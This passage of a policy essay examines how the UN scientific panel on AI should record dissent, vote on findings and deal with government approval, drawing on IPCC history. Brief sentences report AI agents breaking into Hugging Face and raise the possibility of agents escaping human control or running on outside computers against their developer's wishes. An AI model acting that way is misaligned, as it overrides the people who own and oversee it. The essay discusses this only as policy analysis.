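- **Deadline:** For an annual report, challenges close four weeks before publication, voting closes two weeks before, and dissents are due one week before. For an urgent thematic brief, the whole process takes three days.
- **When time runs out:** The last version that received a vote goes in, with its result. If there was no vote, the co-chairs present the competing versions as unresolved. They may not choose a winner or leave the question out.

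The thresholds assume that all forty members vote. If some are absent or step aside because of a conflict of interest, the panel should apply the same proportions to those who remain and require at least thirty votes. Once someone has challenged a sentence, the panel should not count silence as agreement, because a member who does not reply may have missed the email and not assessed the evidence.

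Anonymity protects panel members who depend on governments or companies that might punish them for an unwelcome opinion, but it also prevents readers from judging a dissenter's expertise or interests. The panel could reduce this problem by stating the dissenter's field whenever that would not identify them.

Governments and companies would quote the dissents against findings they dislike. But they can already use the current disclaimer in a similar way, by suggesting that any inconvenient sentence is one that members did not endorse. If the panel published how many members accepted each sentence, it could answer that, say, 38 of its 40 members had accepted that one, and print the other two members' reasons.

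The rule that applies when time runs out affects how experts behave earlier. Under unanimity, an objector can win by stalling until the deadline. If the chair decides, the chair's allies have less reason to compromise as the deadline approaches. Under the proposed rule, neither side can remove the other's position by waiting.

The co-chairs would still have some influence over how the unresolved versions are presented. If one of them has worked on the research in question, the other should decide alone how to present them. For a dispute about a claim from the Safety Report, Ressa would decide. She would not need to be an expert on the subject, because she would only have to present both versions fairly, not decide which is true.

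## What a consensus requirement leaves out

Whatever rule a panel uses, many readers will take its members' agreement as a reason to believe the result, often rightly. If forty experts study different evidence by different methods and reach the same conclusion, the best explanation is usually that the conclusion is true. But if they all relied on the same study, or if some of them kept their doubts to themselves, their agreement adds little to one expert's opinion.

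Condorcet's jury theorem, a result in probability theory, shows how much a majority's reliability depends on the experts' independence. Suppose 41 experts answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are unrelated. The majority will then be right about 90% of the time. If they all take their answer from the same dataset, they are right or wrong together, and the majority does no better than one expert. If the evidence is misleading, so that each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 90% of the time. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, points out that it is unclear which real cases meet the theorem's conditions, or how anyone could tell.

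### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based* proposes three conditions, each a matter of degree, for judging whether knowledge is the best explanation of an agreement. The people who agree should share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms. Several kinds of evidence should support their conclusion, and the group should be socially diverse.

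Philosophers dispute the need for diversity. Miller imagines that several kinds of studies find passive smoking harmless, but that tobacco companies paid for all of them. The evidence would look varied, but a reader should still distrust it. Jacob Stegenga replies that diversity helps mainly by bringing in more evidence and more ways of judging it. In his view, rigorous methods of assessment can keep experts from reading what they like into the evidence, and too much diversity is a hindrance. He may be right in fields that have such methods, but researchers on frontier AI have no agreed way to weigh a developer's test results against an outsider's, so it matters more who the experts are and who pays them.

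Agreement among the UN Panel's members is moderately good evidence by Miller's test. The members have 37 nationalities, but most work in computer science or AI, and much of their evidence comes from the same few companies. People with different backgrounds can also agree for different bad reasons. For example, an executive may predict rapid progress to impress investors, while a campaigner may predict it to get a law passed.

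Experts must also be free to differ in public. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a consensus report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. Miller, drawing on work by the philosopher John Beatty, recounts that the leading geneticists who drafted it disagreed about which doses were safe but hid this from their readers. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on radiation safety, and believed the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

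### Whether experts should aim for consensus

In an experiment discussed in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (Hulme, 2022), groups of similarly qualified experts received identical data and reached quite different conclusions. The paper contrasts this result with the traditional case for consensus, which holds that good reasoning leads everyone from the same evidence to the same conclusion, so a panel that disagrees either has not finished its work or is biased. The result implies that competent people can certainly disagree about the future of AI.

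According to Miller's review, the philosopher of science Miriam Solomon argues that groups that deliberate tend to drift towards extreme views, and that pooling judgements people formed independently works better. She also studied the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health. Such a conference is useful only when there is enough evidence to support a consensus statement but not enough to make one unnecessary, and she found that the institutes usually held theirs too early or too late.

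Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel reply that such conferences answer policy questions that do not come up in ordinary research, and that the participants can explain their reasoning, which would be lost if their opinions were simply averaged. This is a good reply, because a minister who learns that thirty experts disagree with ten still needs to know why.

Others think Solomon has drawn the wrong lesson from research on groupthink, the tendency of close groups to suppress doubts. *Group Deliberation, Social Cohesion, and Scientific Teamwork*, by Deborah Tollefsen, rejects both extremes and looks at how small research teams work. *Collaborative Research, Deliberation, and Innovation* (2014) goes further and argues that consensus in a scientific specialty does not come from deliberation at all. But it accepts that groupthink is a real threat whenever a team must think of alternatives.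 Panel members do this when they list what could go wrong with a new technology, so they have reason to write their lists separately before they meet.

In *Should We Aim for Consensus* (2010), Beatty and Alfred Moore argue that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists, and that demanding it harms their discussion and makes it less transparent. They argue that a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, which improves when there is a minority that the others cannot dismiss. They recommend "deliberative acceptance", in which members let a conclusion stand as the group's position and agree that the group discussed it properly, even if some still think it is wrong.

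Miller's review leaves open whether this could work in practice. One difficulty is that the people who ran a discussion would also certify it. The UN Panel's disclaimer already resembles the first half of the proposal, because members accept the report without endorsing every point. Outsiders cannot check the second half without knowing more about how members settled their disputes. In *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, Solomon likewise urges laypeople to examine how experts reached a consensus before relying on it.

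The word "consensus" can also mislead. Beatty explains in *Consensus* that at the IPCC it means nobody openly objects. A reader therefore can't tell a member who is convinced from one who is tired of arguing.

### What the IPCC left out of its sea-level range

In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. The range came from models of warming oceans, melting glaciers outside the polar regions and the gradual response of ice sheets. It excluded the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would flow into the sea much faster, although such rapid changes had already affected sea level significantly over the previous 15 years. West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres.

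*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, that policymakers then fix on the numbers, and that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than agreement. In extracts that Grist published, the paper compares the IPCC's 2007 summary with the previous one. The new range for sea-level rise was narrower and its upper end lower, even though recent observations had shown how poor the ice-sheet models were. The earlier summary had also estimated what West Antarctica might add after 2100, but the new one did not mention West Antarctica.

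They saw the same pattern in research on the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss with models that almost always left out certain chemical reactions, because most researchers had discounted them. In 1985 other scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and the missing reactions turned out to explain it. Some scientists had been concerned about these reactions, but the assessments had generally played them down.

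*The Limits of Consensus* is a two-page commentary that compares published reports, so it cannot show what the IPCC would have written if it had not sought consensus. In a 2008 letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report*, the climate scientist Susan Solomon and her colleagues called several of the commentary's statements misleading. According to Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, they argued that the IPCC had stated openly that no consensus was possible on how much rapid ice loss might add to sea level rise.

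The IPCC disclosed the gap, but an engineer designing a sea wall needs a figure such as 59 cm, and a warning of "no consensus" does not give her one. A second, much rougher range that included fast ice loss would have helped her more, even if only some of the IPCC's authors had accepted it.

The need for consensus was only one reason the IPCC did not project a range for West Antarctica. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) found that IPCC authors had become less certain about West Antarctica partly because of new research. It also found that the way the IPCC chose people for its writing groups, and how they worked together, made it too difficult for them to project a range. A different voting rule would not have fixed the models or changed who was in those groups.

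Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) made the broader claim that scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". Their cases include predictions of ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They suggest that the cause may be scientists' own norms, such as restraint, scepticism and moderation. If so, a panel that dropped its consensus rule would still be too cautious, because its members would still follow these norms.

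A few cases can show that such caution occurs but not how common it is. Measuring that would require collecting many predictions without knowing how they had turned out, then counting the errors in each direction. The three papers are also not independent, since Michael Oppenheimer co-wrote all of them and all three discuss West Antarctica. They are good evidence that the IPCC mishandled one extreme outcome, but weaker evidence that scientific panels generally understate danger.

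### Thirty experts at 1% and ten at 20%

Suppose a panel asks forty experts for the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years. Thirty answer 1% and ten answer 20%. The median is 1% and the mean is 5.75%. Neither figure shows that the experts form two groups, and no expert answered 5.75%. Under pressure to agree, all forty might sign a statement that a catastrophe is "unlikely", and a government would learn even less from that.

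Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a government could prevent it by spending $30 billion. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of a catastrophe is above 3%. The table includes another common average, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to the high estimates.

| Figure the government uses | Chance | Expected loss without the precaution | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
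| Median | 1% | $10 billion | No |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 2.2% | $22 billion | No |
| Mean | 5.75% | $57.5 billion | Yes |
| Estimate of the ten worried experts | 20% | $200 billion | Yes |

A decision-maker who must act today and has no reason to trust one expert more than another should use the mean, because it gives every estimate equal weight and reflects how large each one is. The median does not reflect how worried the minority is. If the ten experts had answered 90% instead of 20%, the median would still be 1%, while the mean would rise to about 23%.

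But she can make a better decision if she also sees the split. She may think the ten are less reliable than the thirty, but she does not need to decide exactly how much less. The precaution is worth taking unless she gives the ten less than about 11% of the total weight, which is under half their share of the panel.

The split also helps her estimate what research is worth. If a study could establish in time which group was right, and she gave each expert equal weight, she would put the chance that it supported the thirty at 75%. In that case she would skip the precaution and accept an expected loss of $10 billion. If the study supported the other ten, she would spend $30 billion on the precaution. Her expected cost would be $15 billion, compared with $30 billion if she bought the precaution straight away, so the study would be worth up to $15 billion. If all forty experts had answered 5.75%,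 the mean would be the same, but there would be no dispute for the study to resolve.

Few catastrophes can be valued in money, and a government may reasonably spend more than the expected loss to avoid one it could never reverse. This makes the minority's estimate even more important. A panel should publish all forty estimates with the reasons for them, along with the mean for readers who have to act before anyone learns more.

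### Disagreement about frontier AI

The UN Panel most needs to do this on loss of control. At the press event on 21 September 2026, Maria Ressa complained that people had long talked about AI risk as if it were either existential or hardly mattered, according to The Straits Times. She called the truth "far more nuanced". Yoshua Bengio wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can plausibly extrapolate. He said the problem with shouting is that someone else can shout too, and asked for a rational global discussion that included both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

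Bengio distinguishes established facts from extrapolations. Investigators know that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the claim that more capable agents could permanently escape human control is an extrapolation. A panel that requires consensus will find it much easier to agree on facts, yet governments have to make decisions about the extrapolations. If the panel leaves these out because its members disagree, ministers will get them from the most outspoken people instead.

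Ressa's appeal for nuance carries a different risk, which is that people could mistake moderation for accuracy. A report can state any probability in a calm tone, and the truth need not lie between two camps. In the example of the forty experts, an estimate of 5.75% would sound moderate but misdescribe every expert's opinion.

Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of playing down disagreement in its preliminary report. They argue that the panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, yet it presented a broad consensus and noted only that no member endorses every point. They consider disagreement normal among forty experts from different disciplines and regions, and think that making it visible is a large part of a scientific panel's purpose.

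The word "only" is too strong, because the panel does report opposing findings on jobs and opposing views on elections. The criticism is stronger on loss of control, because the preliminary report's list of open questions omits the subject and the September brief gives no probabilities. Readers cannot tell whether the forty members roughly agree about the danger or are as divided as the experts in the example.

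Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel gave catastrophic risk too much prominence, whereas Oppenheimer and colleagues thought consensus had led the IPCC to say too little about an extreme outcome. The two criticisms are compatible, because a panel can write at length about a danger without telling readers how likely its members think it is.

Experts also disagree about the pace of AI progress, and this can hide their disagreement about control. Suppose that loss of control is possible only if progress is fast. One expert thinks fast progress is 80% likely and would bring a 5% chance of losing control. Another thinks it is only 10% likely but would bring a 40% chance. Both arrive at 4% overall and could sign the same statement. Steve Fuller, a sociologist of knowledge, calls it an accidental consensus when people hold the same belief for different reasons. If progress does turn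 out to be fast, the first expert's estimate rises to 5% and the second's to 40%, and a government that relied on their agreement would find its advisers deeply divided when it needed their advice.

### Calibrated language

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), written before the UN Panel existed, Rishi Bommasani argues that AI policy suffers from too little consensus because nobody has an established process for forming it. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to take the lead in forming it. He does not want researchers to pretend to agree, and he recommends learning from the IPCC, whose authors use calibrated language to report uncertainty when they cannot reach consensus.

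The IPCC uses two scales to express certainty, as Jessica O'Reilly explains in De Pryck and Hulme (2022, *Processes*). Authors judge how much evidence there is and how far experts agree about it, then combine the two into one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Where the evidence lets them estimate an outcome's probability, they can instead use a likelihood scale, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They should also keep a "traceable account" so that readers can follow a judgement in the summary back to the chapter behind it.

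The UN Panel could easily adopt the confidence scale for its 2027 report. The scale would help most with ordinary findings and less with loss of control. If experts disagree and have little direct evidence, a finding should be labelled "low confidence", which many people will read as "improbable". The likelihood scale is also too coarse for rare disasters. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" covers any chance up to 10%, so it would describe both the median and the mean in the example.

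Calibrated terms can mislead even when authors use them correctly. In its next assessment, the IPCC gave a "likely range" for sea-level rise, and journalists and bloggers took the top of the range to be a worst case. Church, Clark and colleagues had to correct this in a letter to the journal *Science*. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, so the chance that the true figure lies outside the range could be as high as about one in three.

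O'Reilly notes that the scales also make summaries harder for lay people to read, and that the IPCC's key findings tend to leave out results that can't be graded this way, such as those of small anthropological studies. The UN Panel covers culture and child safety, where much of the evidence is of this kind. In 2021, Saudi Arabia's delegates slowed the approval of an IPCC summary by repeatedly challenging how it used calibrated terms. The UN Panel could avoid some of these problems by grading only claims about evidence and stating plain facts without a grade.

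### Minority statements

The IPCC's procedures allow formal minority reports on its summaries for policymakers, but according to Hulme hardly anyone uses them, so permission alone is evidently not enough. A dissenter has to write the statement, defend it to annoyed colleagues and accept that opponents of the whole report will quote it. A panel that wants to hear from its minority should offer drafting help and set aside space in the report. It could also appoint someone to argue the other side, but Beatty and Moore think good criticism needs people who really hold the dissenting view.

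The best-known drawback of publishing dissent is false balance. If 39 members accept a finding and one rejects it, giving each side a paragraph of equal length makes the panel look evenly split. Printing the number of members on each side, as in the voting rule proposed above, solves most of this problem. Readers also need each side's reasons, because the 39 members may have relied on one study while the dissenter has read a better one.

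A worse problem is that people can use dissent to delay decisions. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway have argued that political actors outside climate science manufactured controversy about it. People who want delay can demand more scrutiny however strong the evidence is, and so can prevent a panel that promises to answer every objection from finishing.

Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner propose a test, which Miller describes in his review. They consider dissent harmful if it meets four conditions together:

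- wrongly rejecting the finding would probably have severe consequences
- the dissenting research violates established standards
- the dissenters refuse to accept risks to producers but tolerate risks to the public
- the two kinds of risk fall largely on different people

The test suits tobacco or climate research better than frontier AI. A researcher who disputes a warning about her employer's models might easily meet three of the conditions. But there are few established standards for testing AI systems, so it would be hard to show that her work violated one. If the panel applied the test loosely, it could silence honest critics, including those who think the dangers are exaggerated.

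Kirstin Borgerson, another philosopher, suggests separating the certainty needed for knowledge from the certainty needed for action. If governments may act on a finding that some experts still dispute, interested parties gain less by prolonging the dispute. Miller answers that a community still has to decide at some point that it has heard enough. A panel can do this by setting a deadline, publishing on time with the dissent included, and reopening the question only when someone brings new evidence.

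### Estimates and scenarios

Structured elicitation is the most direct way to reveal a split like the one in the example. The panel would define an event precisely, such as an AI agent running on outside computers for a month against its developer's wishes, and set a date. Each member would privately write down a probability and their reasons, then read the other members' reasons and estimate again. The panel would publish both rounds. The IPCC's guidance already permits formal surveys of expert views as a basis for probabilities, and Oppenheimer and colleagues thought one would have been useful for long-term sea-level rise.

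The numbers would look more exact than they are. No one has a long record of successful predictions about loss of control, and an expert who writes 1% may mean little more than "I doubt it". The mean also depends on who is on the panel. If people who share the minority's view replaced five of the thirty optimists, it would rise from 5.75% to about 8%. The panel should therefore present the estimates as a record of what its members think, not as a measurement of the danger.

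The panel's mandate may also be an obstacle, because it only allows the panel to synthesise existing research, and a survey of several hundred outside researchers would probably count as a new study. Recording how the forty members judge the published evidence is easier to defend, because they have to make such judgements to write a report.

Scenarios can show where members disagree. The panel could ask for one estimate assuming AI agents keep improving at the current rate, and another assuming progress stalls. The two experts who both said 4% would then give very different answers to the first question, and a government could see in advance what each would estimate if progress stayed fast.

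But readers may mistake a set of scenarios for the full range of possible futures. The IPCC chose its emissions scenarios to represent those in the research literature at the time, without trying to cover every plausible path. As Oppenheimer and colleagues complained, researchers still used them to measure how uncertain future warming was, even though other studies had already described emissions outside the scenarios' range. The UN Panel could guard against this by asking each member how likely it is that none of the panel's scenarios will come true, and publishing the answers next to the scenarios.

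## Whether governments should approve the text

Once experts have agreed on a text, they can publish it, as the UN Panel does, or first ask governments to approve the wording, as the IPCC and IPBES do. Approval makes it harder for governments to disown the findings, but gives each government a chance to weaken or delay findings it dislikes.

### How the IPCC approves a summary

Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), governments approve a report's summary for policymakers line by line, but they only accept its full chapters. Acceptance means they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced, without having agreed on every sentence.

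The summary gets this extra attention because few people read the rest of the report. Hughes (2024) points out in *The Politics of Approval* that the summary's sentences end up in ministers' speeches, news coverage and climate negotiations. The approval session is the last chance to change them.

The co-chairs of the working group preparing an IPCC report draft its summary. Experts and governments comment on the summary while they review the chapters, and governments comment in writing again on the final draft. Delegates then go through the text with the scientists. "The countries are the IPCC," its chair, Jim Skea, said in African Arguments' *We're not quite there yet* (2024). They take all decisions by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence until the others agree to change it.

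Authors have less power in these sessions than some accounts suggest. The IPCC's procedures say only that the coordinating lead authors "should be consulted" to make sure that the summary matches the full report, whereas Bommasani writes that scientists can veto any change that does not reflect the scientific consensus. But when governments approve a summary, they also confirm that it is consistent with the facts in the chapters, so an author who can show that new wording contradicts a chapter has a strong objection. The objection is much weaker if a delegation wants to delete a true sentence or replace a number with an adjective, because the resulting text does not contradict the chapters.

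If governments change the summary so that it no longer fits a chapter, the lead authors must adjust the chapter and list the changes in writing. Apart from minor editing, the procedures allow only changes needed to make the chapter consistent with the summary. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, review comments and authors' responses on its website, so outsiders can check much of what happened before the session.

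IPBES follows a similar process. A smaller meeting, called a contact group, normally discusses the summary line by line. The plenary then approves it with the co-chairs and some of the experts present, and the authors edit the chapters to match it.

### A number that governments moved out of the text

In March 2023, delegates from 195 countries spent a week on the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report. China tried to cut the finding that carbon pollution must fall by two-thirds in 12 years to keep warming to 1.5°C, though it accepted the same statistics in a related chart, according to Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting*. The published summary gives the percentages in a table and describes the cuts as "deep" and "rapid" in the sentences that refer to it. Both words are accurate, but a minister who reads only those sentences does not learn how large the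 cuts must be.

Other governments also disputed the wording. Norway weakened language on cutting emissions, and Saudi Arabia resisted Finland's proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Governments also use approval sessions to ask for stronger statements, as Finland did, but the consensus rule makes such statements easier to block than to add.

EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* concluded that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, had weakened the summary's message. The research institute IISD, whose *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* was the only media outlet allowed to observe the session, found that no single delegation had dominated it. Both may be right, since several delegations can weaken a summary by each softening the one or two sentences that affect them most. The *Bulletin*'s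 reporters could not attend the small "huddles" where delegates discussed the details, so the public record is incomplete.

*Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* (Aberystwyth University, 2024) describes more drastic changes. In it, Hughes, who has studied the IPCC for 15 years, writes that approval has led to the deletion of whole sections and to open conflict between scientists and delegates. Such accounts show that governments change the content of summaries as well as their style. They are less useful for judging the overall effect of approval, because observers tend to record disputes rather than the many sentences that delegates left alone or made clearer.

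### The standoff over the next climate reports

The IPCC began its seventh assessment in July 2023. More than three years later, governments still have not agreed on dates for its three main reports, which cover physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways of cutting emissions. In the six earlier cycles, they took 7 to 23 months to agree on a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the dispute.

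Dozens of countries want all three reports in time for the next global stocktake, a five-yearly review of countries' progress under the Paris Agreement, which will conclude in November 2028. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus want the second and third in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). Supporters of the later date argue that poorer countries need more time to prepare, review and approve the reports, and that their researchers need more time to publish work the reports could cite.

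In October 2026, governments at the IPCC's session in Addis Ababa failed to agree on a timetable for its three reports, the sixth session in a row without agreement. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables still under consideration. Two would finish all three reports by October 2028, and the other two would run into 2029. The session overran, and some delegates from developing countries and small island states had to leave to catch their flights.

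When the session resumed online in December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but again postponed talks on the timetable, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports. They will resume those talks in Singapore in March. According to a French diplomatic source in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*, the countries opposed to publication in 2028 had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work. They gave way to a coalition of countries from five continents, which China had joined.

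Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction, but that some of the comments about inclusivity were legitimate. Zambia's position in Addis Ababa supports her second point. Zambia thought the reports could be ready for the stocktake if the IPCC avoided overlapping review periods and gave developing countries more support. A government that only wanted more time for its experts could have accepted those conditions.

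The authors have so far kept working despite the standoff. But nearly 120 of the 664 warned in an open letter that an assessment cannot serve its purpose if it comes out after the decisions it should inform, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*.

This dispute is about dates rather than wording. A panel could in principle let governments approve its text without letting them set its timetable, but the two are hard to separate in practice, because governments have a stronger case for a later deadline when they have more text to review and approve.

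### What approval achieves and what it costs

The main argument for approval is that a government can hardly dismiss a text it helped to write. Once governments have approved an IPCC summary, they all recognise its findings as a factual basis, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026). Bommasani adds that negotiators in the UN climate talks are not supposed to reopen questions the summary has settled. A small country can therefore cite a finding against a large one without having to prove it first.

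Approval can also improve a text, because delegates will ask about sentences they do not understand. If a delegate misreads a sentence, her minister will misread it too.

But governments commit only to the facts, and they can still argue about what follows from them. Matti Goldberg, who used to work for the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief that countries negotiate first over the summary and then throughout the stocktake, and that this process determines much of the result.

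Reports that governments have not approved can also influence negotiations. For the first stocktake, governments submitted annual reports from the UN Environment Programme, updates from the International Energy Agency and analysis from Oxfam, none of which governments negotiate line by line. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, recalls that IPCC authors and co-chairs also had influence by attending the stocktake's workshops and pushing back when countries made poor arguments. They could have done this equally well with a report that no government had approved.

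The delay caused by government approval would be a bigger problem for AI than for climate. The IPCC's procedures for a synthesis report normally require at least eight weeks of review by experts and governments. Governments must then receive the revised draft eight weeks before the approval session, which lasts five to seven working days. These steps take about 17 weeks, or 119 days, excluding writing time. The UN Panel produced its entire preliminary report in 120 days. At the rates the panel cites, the length of the tasks AI agents can complete would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2 over 17 weeks.

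A few states could also do more damage to a report on AI. If the United States or China objected to a sentence about its own AI companies, few other countries would have both the evidence and the leverage to keep that sentence in the report.

### A council of 40 states

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written at Oxford in April 2025, Morse, Trager and Lall tried to keep some of the benefits of government approval without giving every state a veto.

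Under this proposal, a committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government would write the yearly report, using the work of four specialist groups. An Advisory Council of 40 states, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms, would approve the list of experts and the final report. Each world region would have three or four guaranteed seats, and the rest would be open to any state. The proposal also calls for the leading AI countries to have seats by custom, because the panel would lose credibility without them.

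The experts' text would stand by default. A state that disagreed with a sentence could add a footnote saying so. Changing the sentence itself would require a two-thirds vote of the council, or 27 votes, so any 14 states could block a change.

The Oxford proposal reverses the IPCC's approach. If five governments objected to a sentence about job losses, the IPCC would leave it out until all five were satisfied. Under the Oxford proposal, the sentence would stay in, with up to five footnotes, unless the objectors persuaded 22 more states to remove it.

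The threshold protects the experts less well against a large bloc. If the council's seats matched the UN's membership, the Group of 77 would hold about 28 of them, one more than it would need to change a sentence. The group's members often disagree, but they negotiated as a bloc over the UN Panel's structure. The threshold would also fall if the council ignored abstentions, as the General Assembly does. If ten states abstained, 20 votes would be enough to change a sentence.

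A more serious weakness is that the final vote on the whole report would also need a two-thirds majority, so 14 states could reject it. Those states could not amend a sentence by themselves, but they could threaten to reject the report unless other states backed their amendments. Morse and colleagues do not explain what would happen to a rejected report. The obvious remedy is for the experts to publish it anyway under their own names, with a note that the council did not approve it.

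A footnote that only records a government's dissent does not show whether the government objects because the evidence is weak or because the finding is embarrassing. A finding with a dozen such notes would look more uncertain than it is. The council could require each note to cite evidence or state that the objection is political.

### A process without states

Bommasani's proposal that the AI conference NeurIPS should lead in forming scientific consensus gives governments no role in the text. He suggests starting with three low-cost trials:

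- a standing group of researchers that works on points of consensus all year and reports at the conference
- a special track for papers that survey scientists' views or analyse conflicting evidence
- public debates on disputed questions, with surveys of researchers before and after

He would begin with technical questions that policy depends on. One is which tests of AI models are reliable enough for regulators to use. Another is how a law should identify the models it covers, for example by how much computing power developers used to train them.

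Some researchers would object that policy is outside NeurIPS's scope or that the field is too divided. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy, and that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before they reached a consensus. He adds that people who disagree about an answer can often agree on how to find out more. This last reply is the most convincing, because two researchers who disagree about how dangerous a model is may still accept the same test of its danger.

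No government could delete a sentence from the resulting text, and NeurIPS, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, could draw on far more people than any panel. But the process would still be exposed to outside interests. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on AI industry funding and that companies are well represented among its attendees and leaders. He would manage this as the conference manages conflicts of interest in peer review. Reviewers can step aside from a colleague's paper, but this would hardly work for researchers at AI companies when a question affects the whole industry.

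Bommasani credits the IPCC with involving governments to win their support, but his proposal also leaves this out. A minister would receive the views of a conference in which her country might have had no part. Researchers who cannot get a visa or afford the trip could take part online, as he suggests, but that would not give their governments a stake in the conference.

NeurIPS would be more useful as a source of evidence for the UN Panel. It could, for example, publish a survey of how far researchers agree about the reliability of safety tests, which the panel could then cite.

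### Choosing an arrangement for a yearly report

The table compares what states could do to a contested sentence under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What it takes to change the experts' sentence | What one objecting state can do |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC and IPBES | Consensus of all member states | Hold up the sentence until others compromise |
| Oxford proposal | 27 of 40 states | Add a footnote |
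| UN Panel | States cannot change it | Criticise the report in public |
| NeurIPS proposal | States cannot change it | Criticise the result in public |

The UN Panel's arrangement, which has no approval step, suits a yearly report best. Its experts can use evidence that is only weeks old, and no state can negotiate the removal of a warning. The Oxford proposal would be a reasonable second choice if the experts could publish after a failed vote. However, its council would meet three times a year, and each round of amendments would leave less time for a report that already has to cover seven domains.

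This freedom leaves the panel with weaker support from governments. When states negotiated its independence, they gave up the process that commits IPCC members to a text. A government that dislikes the 2027 report can therefore truthfully say that it never agreed to any of it. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that complete isolation from governments can make scientific findings irrelevant to policymakers.

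The panel could win back some of that support by asking governments for comments instead of approval. It could send all member states a near-final draft about seven weeks before the Global Dialogue in May 2027 and give them three weeks to reply, with each government submitting one set of comments, as at the IPCC. The experts could reject any comment, but they would publish all of them with their answers. If a government asked them to delete a well-supported finding, its request would become public, whereas requests made in closed meetings often stay private. A government that had not objected would find it harder to claim later that the experts had ignored its concerns.

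Governments that still disagreed could add a short statement at the back of the report, naming the sentence they rejected and the evidence against it. This would keep the most useful part of the Oxford proposal without giving states power over the text.

A comment round would favour countries with large ministries. Some developing countries make the same complaint about the IPCC. Three weeks is little time for a government with two officials working on AI. The panel could hold online briefings for each region when it sends out the draft and accept comments by telephone.

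The experts should also present their rules on evidence, dissent and conflicts of interest at one of their meetings with the General Assembly. They should ask states to raise any objections to the rules then, before there are new findings that states might dislike.

Government review and approval would take too long for an urgent thematic brief. Even the IPCC's Technical Papers, which only restate existing reports and don't need government approval, go through two review rounds of at least four weeks each. Together, those rounds take more than twice as long as the UN Panel took to respond to the investigators' reports on the Hugging Face breach. The UN Panel could instead publish its briefs without waiting for governments' comments, then print those comments in the next version.

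States might eventually want to commit to more than this. Every few years, the panel could ask them to formally approve a page or two of findings that change slowly, such as who controls most computing power. Negotiating two pages would take days instead of months, and the yearly reports could go ahead whatever the outcome. But it would be better to wait until the panel has published several reports, because governments that had just gained the right to approve two pages would soon ask to approve the rest.

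## Chairs, secretariat, money and political backing

The UN's member states cannot edit the UN Panel's reports, but the panel still depends on them for money to meet and for readers in the few governments that have power over AI companies. Well-known co-chairs can only partly make up for the money and government attention it lacks.

### What a chair can do and what only states can do

A chair can set priorities, settle wording, recruit people and speak in public. Yoshua Bengio does all of this at the Safety Report. He and Maria Ressa have less authority as chairs of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members chose their own working groups and owe their seats to the Secretary-General and the General Assembly. According to the panel's FAQ, the members elected the two "to facilitate" the new body.

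The co-chairs cannot overrule the other members on the text either. In the United Nations transcript of the June briefing, Bengio recalls that the members discussed in Madrid what would happen if one of them disagreed strongly enough to hold up the report. They agreed that each member would approve or reject the finished text, and that the report would record any rejection at the end. The co-chairs had the same choice as the other members, and nobody rejected the report.

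| What the panel needs | What a chair can do | What only governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Ask for it | Commit public funds |
| Evidence on frontier models | Ask companies to share results | Order companies to share results, or forbid it |
| An audience | Brief diplomats and journalists | Send ministers to the Global Dialogue |
| Action | Explain the evidence | Pass laws and enforce them |

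Two cases from 2026 show how little a chair can do about access to models, since Bengio could have criticised either US decision but not reversed it. In June the US Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues. The US government had also stopped American models from going to the UK AI Security Institute for early safety tests, a block it lifted in October, as TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports.

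### One co-chair from a richer country and one from a poorer one

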